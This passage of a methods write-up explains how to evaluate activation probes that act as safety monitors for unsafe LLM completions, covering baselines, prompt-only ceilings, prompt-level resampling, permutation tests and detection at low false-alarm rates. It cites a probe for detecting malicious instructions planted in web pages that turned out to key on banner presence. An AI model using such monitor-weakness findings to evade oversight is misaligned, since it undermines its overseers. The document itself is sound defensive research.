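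The probe beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 percentage points of accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between folds. When the probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, it beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 points, although its margin over always guessing the most common label was considerably larger.

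The rule protects against crediting a probe for what the prompt's text already shows, but it can be too strict, because a probe that scores below a baseline may still contain information the baseline lacks. On a benchmark with 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from the same model's other attempts at a task and got an AUROC of 0.894. Features of the current run reached only 0.726, but the two together reached 0.923. Researchers should therefore also fit the baseline and the probe together and report the gain over the baseline alone.

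### Choose the layer on training prompts only

A model with 29 layers gives 29 probes to choose from, and luck probably raised the score of the one that does best on the test prompts. If all 29 were equally good and their AUROCs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best probe's measured AUROC would exceed its true AUROC by about 0.04 on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real gap is smaller. Kazei took the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines, and warns that margins within a couple of points of zero may reflect this difference.

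The same applies to the token position, the penalty on large weights and the way of averaging over tokens. Researchers can make all these choices by cross-validation within the training prompts or on a separate validation set. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* fitted its directions on 200 prompts, chose the layer on another 100 and kept the rest for evaluation.

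### Estimate the prompt-only ceiling without inflating it

An evaluation should report the pooled AUROC alongside the baselines and the prompt-only ceiling, which is the highest AUROC that any score based on the prompt alone could reach. The ceiling depends on each prompt's true unsafe rate, but researchers only have the fraction of sampled completions that were unsafe. Sampling noise spreads these fractions out, and the formula for the ceiling counts the extra spread as real differences between prompts.

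Suppose every prompt has a true unsafe rate of 0.5. The prompts don't differ, so the true ceiling is 0.5. With one completion per prompt, however, every observed rate is 0 or 1, and the formula gives a ceiling of 1. The table shows the ceilings that the formula gives on average for large sets of prompts. (These are original calculations.)

| Completions per prompt | All true rates 0.5 (true ceiling 0.50) | True rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 (true ceiling 0.83) | The same spread, using split halves |
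|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not possible |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The last column avoids the inflation. Researchers randomly split each prompt's completions into two halves, rank the prompts by their unsafe fraction in one half, and compute the AUROC of that ranking on the other half. A prompt that by chance had unusually many unsafe completions in the first half will not tend to have unusually many in the second. The ranking is therefore a valid prompt-only score for the second half, and its AUROC can exceed the true ceiling only by chance.

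Split halves usually underestimate the ceiling, because a ranking of the prompts based on half of the completions is imperfect. The raw formula overestimates it. The true ceiling therefore normally lies between the two estimates, and reporting both shows how uncertain it is. With 20 completions in the example, the range is 0.80 to 0.85. With four, it is 0.72 to 0.90, which is too wide to resolve most disagreements about a probe.

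A gap of this size can occur in real data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed ceilings for 18 combinations of model, agent set-up and task domain on tau2-bench, with about four runs per task. The median ceiling was 0.954 when they scored each run by its task's failure rate across all runs, and 0.855 when they excluded the run being scored from that rate.

Bulut used 256 attempts per problem, which makes the estimate much more precise. Scoring each attempt by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.981, so a score that only imperfectly reflected problem difficulty could have matched the early probe's pooled AUROC of 0.849.

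### Resample prompts, not completions

Twenty completions of one prompt share its wording, its topic and much of its activation, so they give much less information than completions of twenty different prompts. A confidence interval computed as if they were independent will usually be too narrow.

A prompt-level bootstrap avoids this. With 200 test prompts, the evaluator draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the completions for each prompt drawn. The evaluator then recomputes the AUROC, repeats the procedure at least a thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Bulut's pooled AUROC of 0.849 came from 1,024 attempts at 128 problems, but resampling by problem gives a wide interval, from 0.735 to 0.919.

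To compare two predictors, researchers should compute both AUROCs on each resample and report a confidence interval for their difference. Some resamples contain easier prompts than others, which tends to raise or lower both AUROCs together, so this variation largely cancels in the difference. Overlapping intervals for the separate AUROCs don't show that the predictors are equally good.

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated the medical equivalent, in which 20 to 80 people each contribute 8 to 30 recordings. The recordings contained no information about the diagnosis, so a correct test should have given a false positive in about 5% of the simulations. A test that treated recordings as independent gave one in 70% to 80%, and adding people did not lower that rate. Resampling recordings gave almost the same error rate.

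Resampling people reduced the error rate to between 10% and 17%. The rate was still too high because the bootstrap does not account for how the classifier was fitted. A permutation test had error rates between 2.5% and 10%. Safety evaluations usually have more than 80 prompts, but with a small set, a prompt-level bootstrap alone may understate the uncertainty.

### Report how many prompts the within-prompt AUROC uses

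The within-prompt AUROC covers only mixed prompts, so a report should give both the number of mixed prompts and the total number of prompts. It should also say whether prompts are weighted equally or by their number of pairs. For the probe on the first four tokens, Bulut got 0.496 when weighting problems by their failures and 0.515 when weighting them by their pairs. Both intervals include 0.5, so the choice of weighting did not change the conclusion. It mattered more for the certainty scores that Zhou and colleagues studied.

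The numbers of safe and unsafe completions determine how small an effect the test can detect. If U and S are the numbers of unsafe and safe completions of a prompt, and the score contains no information about the completion, the pair-weighted within-prompt AUROC varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

√( Σ US(U + S + 1)/12 ) / Σ US

where the sums run over mixed prompts. Ten prompts with ten completions of each kind give 0.042, and a hundred such prompts give 0.013. The formula assumes that the scores have no ties.

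An AUROC near 0.5 can still be compatible with a weak signal. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed a coding agent's activations early in its runs, using 142 tasks that it sometimes completed and sometimes failed. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513. They calculate that their test would detect a true value of 0.554 80% of the time, so the data make a strong early signal unlikely but don't rule out a weak one, such as 0.53.

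### Choose what to shuffle

A probe that relies entirely on a confound will pass a check that many researchers use, in which they shuffle the labels, refit the probe and confirm that the AUROC falls to about 0.5.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe on the activations of agents that operate websites from screenshots. The probe had to detect whether an attacker had added a banner with malicious instructions to a page. It separated attacked from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. When Li and colleagues shuffled the training labels and refitted the probe, it still fitted its training data perfectly but scored 0.492 on the real test labels.

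They then replaced the malicious text with gibberish of the same length, in the same position and style. The original probe separated the gibberish banners from clean pages with the same AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC for separating malicious banners from gibberish ones was 0.489, with an interval from 0.327 to 0.647. Most of the 0.998 therefore seems to come from the presence of a text banner. The probe may have some sensitivity to content, since it separated malicious banners from banners with harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.718, but that test used only five different harmless texts.

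The shuffled-label check couldn't reveal this because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including the banner. A probe refitted on shuffled labels can use neither the malicious content nor the confound, so it scores about 0.5 whether or not the original probe relied on the banner. That result makes it unlikely that the 0.998 came from a coding error or from fitting noise, but it can't show what the original probe detects.

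Chaibub Neto and colleagues swap diagnoses between people but keep every recording with its person, so the confound remains. After each swap, they refit the classifier and test it on the swapped labels. They repeat this thousands of times to get the null distribution for a permutation test. The null hypothesis is that the classifier does not recognise the disease, though it may still recognise people.

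In one of their simulations, 20 people had recordings with no trace of the disease. On a record-wise split, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80, where chance is 0.5. But the median AUROC with swapped diagnoses was 0.77, and about 30% of the swaps scored at least as high as the real labels. With a subject-wise split, the AUROC was 0.57.

A second test checks whether that median of 0.77 could be due to chance, under the null hypothesis that the classifier does not recognise people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffle the measurements across all recordings, which destroys the link between measurements and people, and then repeat the first procedure to get a new median. None of 1,000 shuffles gave a median as high as 0.77. This test takes a lot of computation because each shuffle required refitting 300 classifiers.

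For probes, researchers can swap labels between prompts instead of between people. If every prompt has the same number of completions, they can move each prompt's whole set of labels to another prompt, which preserves the spread of unsafe rates. The test then detects whether a probe looks up individual prompts, which a prompt-grouped split already rules out. It doesn't detect reliance on wording or topic, because the swap also breaks the link between the word "kill" and the unsafe label, so a probe that counts keywords would beat this null distribution.

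Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues test for information about the completion by shuffling outcomes only among runs of the same task, which leaves each task's failure rate unchanged.

| What the researchers shuffle | What a probe can still use | What a result above the null distribution supports |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels, across all completions | Nothing | Some link between activations and labels |
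| Whole sets of labels, between prompts | Recognition of training prompts | More than look-up, though possibly only wording or topic |
| Labels among completions of one prompt | Everything about the prompt | Information about the completion |

Whichever kind of shuffle researchers choose, they have to repeat every step that uses the labels each time they shuffle. In simulations with no real effect, Alve chose the best of eight classifiers and then ran the permutation test on that one alone. The test reported an effect in 24% of simulations, compared with 4% when every permutation repeated the choice among the eight. These percentages are rough because each comes from at most 30 simulations. A researcher who searches over 29 layers should likewise repeat the search after each shuffle, and rebuild any cross-validation folds that balance the labels.

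### Report detections at a low false-alarm rate

AUROC summarizes a probe's performance across every possible threshold, but a monitor on live traffic can only use thresholds that rarely flag safe cases. As the threshold falls, the probe catches more unsafe cases and flags more safe ones. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of unsafe cases caught against the share of safe cases flagged, which is the false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates below 1% take up one hundredth of the horizontal axis, so the probe's performance there can change the AUROC by at most 0.01.

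*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compares detectors of harmful requests on both measures. The first three rows are averages over 12 models.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for ranking | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of class means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle from a fitted direction | 0.962 | 60.7% |
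| Safety classifier with 9 billion parameters | 0.94 | 30% |

The first two differ by 0.007 in AUROC, but the second misses nearly 50% more harmful prompts than the first. The measures can also diverge when a probe is used on a related model. On the chat version of Gemma 3, a direction fitted on the base version had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A direction fitted on the chat version itself had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 75.1% at the same rate.

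Estimating this figure takes many safe examples from many prompts. With 2,000 safe completions, a 1% false-alarm rate means 20 false alarms. If the test has 20 completions per prompt, one unusual prompt could cause all 20 false alarms, so the confidence interval should also come from resampling prompts. For a monitor in use, the threshold has to come from data outside the test set.

### An invented report, line by line

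In a hypothetical evaluation, researchers sample 20 completions for each of 200 test prompts that did not appear in training. About half of the 4,000 completions are unsafe, and the prompts' unsafe rates are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.

| Reported figure | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Prompt-only ceiling: 0.83 | The prompts differ enough in risk for a score with no information about the completion to reach 0.83. This describes the test set, not the probe. |
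| Text baseline: 0.76 | Words alone rank new prompts by risk fairly well. |
| Prompt-end probe: 0.80 | The activation may rank prompts better than word counts do. It cannot distinguish completions of one prompt. |
| Probe at response token 20, pooled: 0.84 | The score ranks completions well over the whole test set, for whatever reason. |
| The same probe, within-prompt: 0.62 | Given a safe and an unsafe completion of one prompt, the probe ranks the unsafe one higher 62% of the time. |

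The increase from 0.76 to 0.80 needs a confidence interval, computed by resampling prompts. A classifier trained on text embeddings would be a stricter baseline than one trained on word counts.

The 0.62 is the most direct evidence of information about the completion. If rates are spread evenly, about 181 of the 200 prompts should be mixed, and the formula for the standard deviation gives roughly 0.012. That puts 0.62 about ten standard deviations above 0.5, far too much for chance. An interval for the 0.62, again from resampled prompts, would show how precise the estimate is. A text classifier limited to the same 20 tokens would show whether the activations contain anything that the words do not.

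A signal can be real but too weak to act on. In simulations with recorded coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The AUROC a safety monitor needs would depend on how harmful a missed unsafe response is, but an AUROC of 0.62 leaves many errors.

Whether the probe's score of 0.84 is above the true ceiling, estimated at 0.83, depends first on how the researchers made that estimate. If they used the raw unsafe fractions, the true ceiling is probably nearer 0.81, which would put the probe further above it. If they used split halves, the true ceiling is probably nearer 0.86, which would put the probe below it.

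The researchers should then compute a confidence interval for the difference between the probe's pooled AUROC and the ceiling. To do this, they should resample the 200 prompts, recompute both numbers each time, and check that the whole interval lies above zero. If it ran from −0.01 to 0.03, for example, the probe could still be below the ceiling. The raw-fraction ceiling is the safer comparison because it tends to be too high.

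A rough calculation gives another reason for caution. Suppose scores follow normal distributions, and what the probe knows about the prompt is independent of what it knows about the completion once the label is fixed. One can then convert each AUROC to z = Φ⁻¹(AUROC) and add the squares. Information about the prompt worth 0.80 and information about the completion worth 0.62 combine to

Φ( √(0.842² + 0.305²) ) ≈ 0.81

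To reach 0.84, the probe would have to estimate the unsafe rate of almost every prompt exactly. The first 20 tokens might reveal a prompt's risk much better than the prompt-end probe did. Most of the gain from 0.80 to 0.84 would then still come from information about the prompt. Otherwise, the 0.84 is probably partly luck. The researchers can use the 0.62, but not yet the 0.84, to claim that their probe detects something about individual completions.
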